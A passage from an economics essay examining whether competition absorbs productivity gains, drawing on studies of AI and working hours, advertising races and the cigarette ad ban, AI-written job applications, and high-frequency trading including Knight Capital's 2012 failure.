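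When the researchers asked associates how they would like to take a 5% raise, about two thirds chose to work 5% less for the same pay. Firms had good reason not to offer this, because a shorter week would attract the lawyers who most wanted to work less, whom partners were trying to avoid. Like Schelling's hockey players, most associates would have preferred a different norm, but none could safely ask for shorter hours alone, because the request would suggest a lack of commitment.

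Two firms are a small sample, and competition for promotion isn't the only reason for their long hours. Law firms commonly bill clients by the hour, so partners profit from a long week even if they learn nothing from it about an associate's character. Still, the study shows why associates might not go home earlier even if a tool halved the time needed to draft a contract. As long as partners read hours as a sign of commitment, an associate who finishes early has to find something else to do. The tool could shorten the week if it gave partners a better way to judge associates.

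### American and Danish hours after ChatGPT

Jiang and colleagues compared working hours before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made generative AI widely available. They used diaries from 2022 and 2023 in which each respondent accounted for a single day. They ranked occupations by how much generative AI could help with the work and checked whether hours rose more in those near the top. They left out the technology sector because they wanted to study people who use AI rather than those who build it. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week.

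This is a surprisingly large effect for the first year of a new tool. The comparison rests on 8,148 diaries, and its margin of error runs from about 0.9 to 6.6 hours. As late as August 2024, only 24% of American workers used generative AI at work, according to a survey cited in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). If half the workers in the more exposed occupations had used it in 2023 and nobody in the less exposed ones had, each user would have had to work 7.5 more hours a week to produce the average that Jiang and colleagues report. People without the tool may also have worked longer to keep up with those who had it, as the absorption claim would predict, but the diaries can't confirm this because they don't record who used AI.

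Something unrelated to AI could also have lengthened hours in exposed occupations. Jiang and colleagues allow for changes in each state and industry, but many exposed occupations involve office work, which was still changing after the pandemic. The comparison covers only one year on either side of the release, so it can't show whether hours in these occupations were already rising.

A second analysis covers 2004 to 2023 rather than a single year, and measures exposure by how closely AI patents match the tasks in each occupation. The same increase in exposure goes with 2.25 more hours a week, or about half that when the researchers compare each occupation with itself over time. However, the patents cover inventions as varied as auto-completion and video doorbells, so the result is more about two decades of software than about chatbots.

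*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers to identify who used chatbots, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, programmers and teachers. After ChatGPT appeared, the hours of people who adopted chatbots followed the same path as those of similar people who didn't. The estimates rule out an average change of more than 2%, which is less than an hour in a full-time week. The 11 occupations also kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark. This second result is more comparable to the American study because it would also reflect longer hours among non-users.

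The two findings may both be right. Official records can miss unpaid evening work by salaried staff, which a diary should capture. Denmark also has much stronger unions than the United States, which may have kept employers from lengthening the week. But the Danish study is larger and measures actual use of AI, so the American estimate is weak evidence that chatbots add hours to the week.

### What workers do with the time they save

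The best evidence that office AI saves time comes from Microsoft's randomised trial of Copilot, its own assistant for email, documents and meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, about half of whom received the tool. Workers given Copilot spent 12 fewer minutes a week reading email, and those who actually used it spent 31 fewer. The later paper by Dillon and colleagues covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms and uses a broader measure of time on email, which averaged 11.7 hours a week before the trial. On this measure, workers with access saved 1.3 hours a week and regular users saved 3.6.

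Copilot users completed documents somewhat faster, but they spent as long in meetings as before and didn't write significantly more documents. Microsoft's software logs can't show whether anyone went home earlier. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting competition between workers, because the median worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. Most teams had therefore not reached the point at which everyone is faster and managers start to expect more.

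In Denmark, most of the saved time went back into work. An earlier version of the study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. In the 2026 version, 85% of users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent saved time on other tasks, and about 30% that they spent more time on the same tasks. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. (Respondents could give more than one answer.)

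Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work in the Danish survey was checking the tools' output or making sure their use followed the rules. Many teachers reported that they now have to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said chatbots had given them extra work. When pupils use AI to finish essays sooner, teachers spend longer deciding who wrote them.

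Korean workers seem to have kept more of the gain for themselves. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) asked 5,512 workers in the early summer of 2025 how many hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, it had reduced working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, the reduction was 1.4%. The time workers saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work.

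These figures are workers' own estimates of what AI had changed, with no comparison group. More than a third of users also said their output had fallen, and many explained that they were still getting used to the tools, so some of the lost output may return later. But the general picture is plausible, since employees who finish early have a reason not to tell the boss, who may give them more work. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* describes similar behaviour in research by the video-call company Zoom, which found that workers recovered about 30 minutes a day and used some of it for errands and exercise.

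Such slack is hard to see from outside. Payroll records would show no change in hours if the Danish worker filled a spare hour with another task, or if the Korean worker spent it reading the news. Flat recorded hours could therefore mean that work has become more intense or more relaxed.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, followed an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months and reported their findings in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), a Harvard Business Review article. The company didn't require anyone to use AI, but employees who did worked faster and took on a wider range of tasks, including some that had belonged to colleagues with other skills. They also kept more tasks going at once and let work spread into breaks and evenings. The study can't show how common this is, because it covered one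 company and had no comparison group, but it does show that work can expand without orders from management, at least among people who find the tools exciting.

ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors what employees do on their computers, compared 9,140 employees at 467 firms between April and September (Sugue, 2026, *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study*). AI users had workdays of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, against 7.6 hours for non-users. AI may not have caused the difference, despite the article's headline, because people with long days and heavy workloads may have more reason to use it. The comparison doesn't follow the same people from before they adopted AI, so it can't rule this out.

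ActivTrak's other publications give mixed evidence. *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* reported in March 2026 that the average workday had shrunk by 2% while the use of AI surged. ActivTrak has also written that its most advanced group of AI users has shorter workdays. The evidence from a poll for Hubstaff, which also sells software for tracking employees' time, is no stronger. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*, 46% of AI users said that their employers now expected them to handle more, but only 26% put saved time into extra work, a much smaller share than in Denmark.

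### Competition for rank, bargaining power and the value of an hour

Suppose an accountant can now prepare five tax returns in the time that four used to take, and she starts working later. She may do so because each hour now earns her more. Her employer may have noticed the spare time and raised her quota, knowing that she would struggle to find another job. Or she may be competing for promotion with a colleague who has the same software. A time diary would record the same longer day in all three cases.

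Two questions would help to tell these causes apart. The first is whether the accountant would accept shorter hours and proportionally lower pay if this didn't harm her career. If she stays late for the money, she will refuse. The second is whether she would still accept if the offer didn't protect her chances against her colleague. If the pressure comes only from her employer, she would still say yes, but if she is competing for promotion, she might agree only if her colleague had to cut his hours too. The law-firm study comes nearest to this test because it covers both what associates wanted and why they couldn't get it.

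Jiang and colleagues propose and test three channels through which AI lengthens the working day. The first is that when AI complements a worker's skills, each hour produces more, which gives both the worker and the employer reason to add hours. Between 2004 and 2023, occupations that AI complemented more had longer hours and higher hourly wages. The higher pay is hard to explain if employers simply extracted more work from people with no alternative. But employees in more exposed occupations also rated their jobs slightly lower on the website Glassdoor, by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. One would expect people who chose longer hours for good pay to be more satisfied.

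The second channel is monitoring. An employer who can see what staff are doing can reward effort more precisely and leave less room for idleness. Jiang and colleagues studied occupations that people could do from home when the pandemic began in 2020. Employees whose work AI could monitor more easily increased their hours afterwards, with a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of ease of monitoring corresponding to an extra 2.2 hours a week. Self-employed people, who have no boss, showed no such increase. Higher productivity alone should have lengthened both groups' hours, because self-employed people also benefit when an hour of their work becomes more productive. Such monitoring would also threaten the quiet afternoons that Korean workers seem to have gained.

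The third channel depends on how well off workers would be if they left their jobs. Workers who get a good share of the gain from AI can afford more leisure, which holds hours down. The link between AI and long hours was weaker where workers had more bargaining power, by 2.9 hours a week where employers had many vacancies to fill and by 0.75 hours where no small group of companies dominated hiring. The paper says that hours grew most in "competitive labor markets", a confusing term for markets where workers have little power, since competition among employers for staff had the opposite effect.

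Competition between companies for customers also mattered, though the evidence is thinner. On one of two measures, the increase in hours was 1.55 smaller in industries where companies had more power over prices, while the other measure showed no statistically significant difference. Jiang and colleagues reason that a company with many close rivals must pass its gains on to customers, leaving little to share with staff. This would be ordinary price competition, not a race for rank. All these market comparisons use the data for 2004 to 2023, and none tests what happened after ChatGPT.

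The American data can therefore separate monitoring from higher productivity fairly well, and they give some support to the idea that bargaining power matters. They don't isolate competition for rank among employees. An indirect check is to look at occupations where the normal week was already 45 hours or more, since a contest in long hours is perhaps most likely there. Jiang and colleagues found no increase in working hours in these occupations after ChatGPT's release, but they had only 925 diaries from them, too few to rule out a large increase.

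The studies also don't settle who captures the gain. In *You'll Spit Take When You Hear How Little Time Workers Are Saving*, Tangermann reports that the 2025 version of the Danish study found that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. The 2026 version finds no measurable effect on earnings, and 97.7% of chatbot users said there had been none. The rest may have gone to employers as profit, to customers as better service, or into tasks that nobody needed. Jiang and colleagues don't measure the customers' share, but they find higher profits at American companies whose staff were more exposed to AI, which suggests that owners received part of the gain.

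Some of the gain may also have gone into competition between colleagues. To find out how much, researchers would need to ask people who use AI at work the two questions about shorter hours, one in which their colleagues' hours stay the same and one in which everyone's hours are cut together. The American, Danish and Korean studies didn't ask either question.

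## Advertising and job applications

Economists have studied competition between advertisers for much longer than competition between colleagues, which is hard to see from outside, because advertisers compete in public and keep accounts of what they spend. If AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, will companies keep the savings, lower their prices or advertise more? Job applications raise the same question, because applicants are advertising themselves.

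### Informing buyers or taking them from rivals

In 1919 the economist Alfred Marshall distinguished constructive from combative advertising. Companies use constructive advertising to tell people that a product exists, where to find it or what it does, and combative advertising to win buyers from a rival by repeating a familiar message. A new bakery can tell the neighbourhood it has opened, whereas two soft-drink makers whose brands everyone knows mostly compete for the same customers. Only combative advertising is a race for rank, because each company's messages cancel the other's and the number of buyers stays the same.

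*The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell 2003) surveys a century of research and concludes that advertising is often combative, though no single account fits every market. One of the larger studies, by Jean-Jacques Lambin (1976), covered 107 brands in eight western European countries, mostly in the 1960s. When a brand advertised more, its own sales rose, its rivals' sales fell and the rivals tended to advertise more in response. Lambin found only limited evidence that advertising enlarged the market. In most of the research Bagwell reviews, the effect of advertising on sales largely wears off within a year, so a company has to keep paying for advertising to keep its lead.

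Advertising enlarges some markets. It was associated with higher total sales of oranges and cars in the United States, but not of instant coffee in the United Kingdom. For American cigarettes, one study found that advertising raised total sales and three found no such effect. These results are hard to interpret because companies also advertise more when sales are good. They also don't show what share of advertising is combative, and one advertisement can both inform new buyers and take customers from a rival.

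Hamilton points out in *Informative Advertising in Concentrated, Differentiated Markets* that even a perfect classification of advertising as informative or combative wouldn't show how much of it is wasteful. Suppose a plumber's informative leaflet reaches a household that already has a plumber almost as good. The household gains very little from switching, while the new plumber gains a whole job that the old one loses. Combative advertising can also have useful side effects. Nakamura (2005) notes in *Underestimating Advertising* that advertising pays for television and radio programmes, so audiences benefit even when two soft drink brands are only competing for each other's customers.

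### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

The United States banned cigarette commercials from television and radio in January 1971. If those commercials were mainly combative, the ban should have worked like Schelling's helmet rule. Every company would have saved money without losing its place in the market, and smokers would have bought about as many cigarettes as before.

Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, reports that cigarette companies' advertising spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its earlier level within five years. High inflation in the 1970s would account for part of any rise in nominal dollars. Much of the money moved to print, according to *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999). EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* and a companion entry describe the same shift and add that companies sponsored motor races, which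 could still put a brand's name on television. Treaties that limit one kind of weapon can likewise push spending into another.

Qi estimated a model of the industry to explain the recovery. In the version published in the RAND Journal of Economics, 74% of the rise after the ban comes from how competition among the companies develops over time, and 26% from learning, presumably about how to use the remaining media. Either way, the companies still had a reason to advertise after the ban closed their favourite channel.

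Economists disagree about whether the companies profited from the ban. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that it weakened competition and that industry profits rose. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) had reached a similar conclusion by studying how tobacco share prices responded to news of the ban. Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin (1999) used the same method but found no gain, possibly because share prices depend on the profits investors expect over many years. If investors foresaw that advertising would recover, a few years of lower advertising spending would have had little effect on share prices. Such studies also depend on knowing when investors learned of the ban, which is hard to determine when a law spends months in Congress.

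The effect on smoking is no clearer. Cigarette sales rose after the ban, and *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* found that advertising had no significant effect on demand either before or after it. One would expect this from combative advertising. However, an article published by the Cato Institute points out that anti-smoking messages went off the air along with the commercials, so smokers also heard fewer reasons to quit. Tremblay and Tremblay (1999), in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, add that a ban can reduce smoking indirectly, because companies facing less competition raise their prices and people then buy fewer cigarettes.

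Broader bans seem to work better. Saffer and Chaloupka, in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimate that a comprehensive set of bans reduces tobacco consumption by about 6%. They expected a settlement between American states and the tobacco industry that ended outdoor advertising to have little effect on advertising spending or smoking. A company that loses its billboards can spend the money on magazine ads instead, but a comprehensive ban leaves it few other places to advertise.

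The ban also seems to have protected the leading brands. They had been losing market share before 1971, but Eckard found that their shares held steady afterwards. Smokers became more likely to keep buying the same brand, according to *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986). Quebec banned advertising aimed at children, and *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found that older, better-known cereals gained there at the expense of newer ones. The established companies may have seen the lost advertising as a costly stalemate, but it had helped newcomers take their customers, so a common rule that keeps everyone in place benefits the leaders most.

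Cigarette advertising used up money, but companies didn't cut safety margins to pay for it. Regulation's *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986) argues that competition even made cigarettes safer, because companies rapidly improved their designs after medical experts called for changes. On this account, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertisements, stopped the improvements when it restricted what companies could tell smokers. The benefit to health was probably smaller than the advertisements implied, because people who switch to low-tar cigarettes tend to inhale more deeply. Still, companies may compete on safety when customers care about it and can be told which product is safer.

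### AI-made political advertisements

AI makes a commercial cheaper to produce, but it doesn't make viewers' attention less scarce. A campaign that saves money on actors and film crews can spend it on showing the commercial more often. Elections are a good place to look for this shift in spending because the number of seats is fixed. They resemble the Tullock contest, in which cheaper effort leaves total spending unchanged.

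Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, up from roughly $60,000 in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Spending grew quickly as the vote approached. In early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 advertisements that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. By mid-October the project had found 220, backed by at least $137 million in spending, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

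That is an average of more than $600,000 for each advertisement, so even a large saving on production would be small beside the cost of reaching voters. These totals don't show that AI made campaigns spend more, because much of the money might otherwise have promoted ordinary commercials. Spending on all midterm advertising was already close to $2 billion in May, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, so AI-made advertisements accounted for less than a tenth of the final total.

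The race was also one-sided, since Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements in Deck's count. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos and were betting that voters' dislike of them would hurt the Republicans. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence that such advertising can backfire, although more than half of campaign consultants use AI regularly. Cheap AI advertising doesn't start an arms race if one side expects it to backfire. Both parties may still have used AI for work that voters don't see, such as drafting emails.

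Openness with voters suffered more visibly than any budget. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI-made videos carried no notice that AI was used. *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (Bonn, 2026) describes the new ads as harder to spot, so voters may not recognize them without a notice. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) connects the missing notices to laws that vary by state. A campaign that labels its own videos probably makes them less persuasive, and gains nothing if its opponent leaves the label off. A national rule requiring labels would impose the same disadvantage on both campaigns.

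### Why a good cover letter used to mean something

A careful cover letter can help an applicant even if the employer has no interest in good writing. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that an otherwise useless effort can reveal ability if it is easier for able people. Suppose a careful letter takes $2 worth of an able programmer's time and $10 worth of a weak one's, and raises either one's expected earnings by $5. Only the able programmer will write it, so the employer can treat it as a sign of ability. If AI reduces the time to a few cents' worth for both, both will send a letter, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

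In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether this happened on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs, each with a budget between $30 and $250, that employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024. These jobs attracted 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short letter. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through this period, and in April 2023 the website gave paying members a tool that writes the letter with one click.

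The researchers used a language model to score letters from 0 to 18. Most of the points were for evidence that the applicant had read the job description and understood the task. Letters copied almost unchanged from an earlier application earned none of these points. The website also recorded how long each applicant took to apply after opening the job description.

Before ChatGPT, the letters worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Applicants who took longer wrote more specific letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation (about three points) better than average improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67.

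| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut equal in value to a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut equal in value to a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The later figures for time, scores and price cuts come from applications after late March 2024, by which time people had had more than a year to adjust. Letters were then better on average, and those written with the website's own tool scored 11.9. But a letter one standard deviation better was worth only $14.85, even though a standard deviation had grown to more than four points. A better letter no longer predicted a successful job. Among letters written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower, perhaps because some applicants rewrote the AI's draft in their own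 words.

This differs from the escalation in combative advertising. After two soft-drink makers double their advertising, each still loses customers if it stops advertising. Once employers ignore the letters, applicants have little reason to keep improving them, and a contest that used to take up their time could end. Employers would then have to find able workers in some other way.

### What happened to the effort and to hiring

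The contest was still going on in 2024. Applicants spent about a quarter less time on each application than before, but each job attracted more than twice as many applications. Multiplying the average time per application by the average number of applications per job suggests that applicants together spent about 68 minutes on each job, up from 43. This is a rough estimate, since the website recorded usable times for only about 70% of applications. Employers filled almost the same share of jobs as before, so the extra applications mostly reduced everyone's chances, and the average application was less than half as likely to succeed.

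AI does not account for all of this. The number of applicants rose from about 92,000 to 134,000, and some may have come because they had lost other work. Only 14% of the later applications used the website's tool, although other applicants surely used ChatGPT undetected. The average applicant spent about 15 minutes in total on these jobs in each period, so most of the added time came from new applicants rather than from the same people working harder. This resembles the entry of new rivals in the Tullock model.

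Employers responded by seriously considering about 17 applications per job instead of 12, but the number they passed over still rose from about 17 to 45. They also seem to have relied more on reputation. They valued a reputation one standard deviation better as much as a price cut of $27.96 before ChatGPT and $46.24 afterwards. Reviews from past customers are harder to produce with AI than a letter, but an able newcomer has no reviews. By 2024, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the site, up from 71%.

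Other things changed between the two periods, including what employers wanted done, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data to isolate the effect of the letters. They then removed the letters from the model, so that applicants competed only on price and on what employers could already see, such as reputation. Employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need more money to take a job, perhaps because they had better alternatives, and without a letter to justify the higher price, they lost to cheaper rivals.

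Average wages fell by 5% in the simulation. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent any time on letters. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower pay made up for weaker hires. Letters that took no time to write therefore mainly crowded out work for able people. Neither side had a safety margin to cut, and the total loss was small, at about 1% of the market's total value to everyone in it.

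The simulation probably overstates the harm in some ways, because real letters still had some value in 2024 and AI may have made the weaker programmers better at the job itself. But it leaves out the time employers spend sorting through more applications. Coding jobs on one website are also a special case, because an employer hiring for a permanent post can interview the candidates, while a customer spending $100 to have a website built can hardly justify the time.

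Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could use tests that AI can't game, or hire people for short trials and judge their work. Trials would help able newcomers prove themselves, but they take far longer than a 90-second application. If every employer asked for one, applicants could end up spending more time competing for jobs than they did before AI. AI-written applications should do less damage where applicants have less need to outdo one another. Galdin and Silbert expect that when jobs are plentiful, people will use AI to explain what kind of work they want, which would help employers find the right person. Such letters are closer to Marshall's constructive advertising.

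## High-speed trading

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and part of their profit comes from reacting first to public news. Their competition can be measured more precisely than that among advertisers or job applicants, because stock exchanges can time every order to a millionth of a second. Technology has made these firms many times faster, so economists can check what the extra speed earned them.

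### How reacting first pays

Suppose the same share trades in New York and Chicago. In each city a market maker, a firm that stands ready to trade at posted prices, buys the share at $9.99 and sells it at $10.01. It earns the difference, called the spread. A large buy order then pushes the New York price up to $10.05. The Chicago offer at $10.01 is now out of date, and anyone who buys at that price before the market maker cancels the offer makes 4 cents a share. Profiting this way is called latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

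The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so the first buyer takes the shares and a buyer who arrives a millionth of a second later gets nothing. A firm that cuts its reaction time from 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 9 beats every rival that still takes 10. Once the rivals also reach 9, the firm loses its advantage and nobody earns more than before.

In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish (2023) recounts in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* that the cable was soon obsolete. Investors ultimately pay for such projects. Suppose ten equally fast firms see news that makes an offer posted by one of them outdated. That firm cancels in time in only one race out of ten, and it covers its losses in the other nine by charging everyone a wider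 spread.

### Shorter gaps and steady profits

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies two securities that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices move together over an hour or a minute, but for milliseconds at a time one moves before the other. The median price gap that traders could exploit lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout. The number of gaps rose and fell with market volatility and did not decline as traders got faster.

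This is close to a direct measurement of absorption. Firms became quick enough to close the gaps about fourteen times faster, but the profit per gap stayed about the same. A firm that had kept its 2005 equipment would have lost nearly every race by 2011, so each had to keep investing to hold its place. Outsiders gained little, since prices in the two cities came into line only about 90 milliseconds sooner, and Budish points out that companies publish their quarterly earnings only once every 8 billion milliseconds.

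The profit figures don't include what the firms spent on cables, computers and programmers, so the winners could in principle have kept most of the money. The model by Budish and colleagues rules this out by assuming that new firms enter until being fast is no longer profitable. Together, the firms then spend as much on speed as the prize is worth, which is complete dissipation. Suppose the prize is $100 a day and being fast costs each firm $20 a day. Five firms will enter. If the cost falls to $10, ten will enter, and total spending will still be $100. The spread doesn't narrow either, because in the model it depends on how often prices jump and how often investors trade, not on the cost of speed. Lowering the cost of effort also left total spending unchanged in the Tullock contest.

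Real firms probably keep some of the prize, because few can enter at this level. American stock exchanges take another part. According to Budish, they earn more than $1 billion a year from selling speed technology, such as faster connections and data. They resemble the toolmaker in the earlier contest, who collected a fee from both rivals without improving either's chances.

The prize does not always stay constant. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studied a form of arbitrage on cryptocurrency exchanges that takes two trades in quick succession. On Binance, the usual delay between the trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10, while the profit per pair of trades declined. Competition may have reduced both, though the study offers this only as a hypothesis.

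### What the race costs investors

The S&P 500 gaps were worth about $75 million a year, but they are only one opportunity among hundreds. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) makes a broader estimate, using records that Britain's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeeded. These records also include every attempt to buy or cancel that came too late, so the researchers could see the losers of each race as well as the winner. They examined about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

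An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Because the margins were so small, luck decided some races. In about 4% of them, the winner's message had reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races accounted for 22% of the trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

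The average race was worth only about £2. Profits from the races came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 42 pence per £10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would lower the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and $5 billion in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the global figure. For that figure, they assume that other markets resemble London, and they exclude bonds, currencies and futures.

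Newer estimates are scarce. The same researchers estimated $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, but they did so by applying the 2015 relationship to 2020 trading. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that orders at the Chicago exchange group CME also arrive within microseconds of one another. Races are the leading explanation, but CME's public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm it. The size of the race today is therefore uncertain, and will probably remain so until another regulator demands the full records.

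Defenders of high-speed trading say it has made trading cheaper for ordinary investors. Trading costs fell a great deal as computers replaced people on trading floors, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites research in which algorithmic trading narrowed spreads. But Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The S&P 500 gaps still lasted about a tenth of a second in 2005, so the later race to react within milliseconds and then microseconds can explain only a small part of the savings.

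In theory, a faster exchange could raise or lower trading costs. It lets market makers correct old prices sooner, but it also means that more of the orders they fill come from other fast traders. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises research finding that the spread widens only when news is frequent compared with orders from ordinary investors.

The defenders are right that investors came out ahead overall. Automation gave them large savings, and the race for speed accounts for about a sixth of what they still pay to trade. The claim that competition absorbs productivity gains fits the later gains in speed much better than the computerisation of trading as a whole.

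### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Checking each order for mistakes takes time, so trading firms competing over microseconds have a reason to check less. Budish lists this among the drawbacks of continuous trading, citing work by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. The best-known software failure at an American trading firm happened on August 1, 2012, at Knight Capital, which then accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares.

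*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the regulator's account. The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new program for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written software to take part. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the software in stages on its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that notified this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new software reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

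When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept buying and selling without registering that it had filled them. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that worked, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Cheap precautions would probably have prevented this. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Its systems had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. Ten months earlier the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when it mistakenly traded on test data,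 and it had fixed that one system without reviewing the rest.

The order does not establish that haste or competition caused these lapses. The timetable was tight, since the SEC approved the exchange's program on July 3, four weeks before it opened, and a firm that missed the first day might have lost business. But Knight may have started work before the approval, and the SEC did not find that the deadline led anyone to skip a check. Two of the most important mistakes dated from 2003 and 2005, long before there was a deadline. Knight also settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. Carelessness explains the failure at least as well as rivalry does, because Knight bore nearly all of the loss and so had a strong reason to pay for a second technician.

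Speed made the error more expensive, since the server could place millions of orders while people were still looking for the fault. Some other investors also bought or sold at bad prices, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

Since 2011 the SEC had required Knight and every other broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they go out. But Knight's staff had concluded that the firm met the requirements. In March 2012 its chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and the SEC found the certificate defective because it didn't state that the firm's controls actually complied with the rule. More than a year after the loss, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to a press release from the SEC (2013).

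### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose removing the reward for tiny differences in speed. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clear them together at a single price. Buyers who bid more than that price and sellers who asked for less would trade, and it wouldn't matter who had sent an order first within the interval.

A speed advantage of 100 microseconds would then matter only if news arrived in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, which is one thousandth of the time between auctions. Even then, the fast firms would have to compete on price. If a market maker's old offer stands at $10.01 and the share is now worth $10.05, several firms will bid for the share and push the price up to almost $10.05. The market maker loses little, so it can charge investors a narrower spread. Rules on the speed of AI development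 can't copy this method directly, because users may benefit from getting a better model a month earlier.

Batching delays trades. With auctions every tenth of a second, an order waits 50 milliseconds on average, which hardly matters to a pension fund, but longer intervals leave prices out of date. Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for years. Aldridge reports that the market worked better overall after the exchange shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. When it switched to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while large companies' shares changed little. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. These results are evidence against auctions every five seconds, but that interval is fifty times as long as the one Budish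 and colleagues suggest.

European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. In 2019 the European Union's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from another market, so they don't show what would happen if auctions replaced continuous trading. The American exchange IEX instead delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update certain waiting orders before a fast trader can exploit them.

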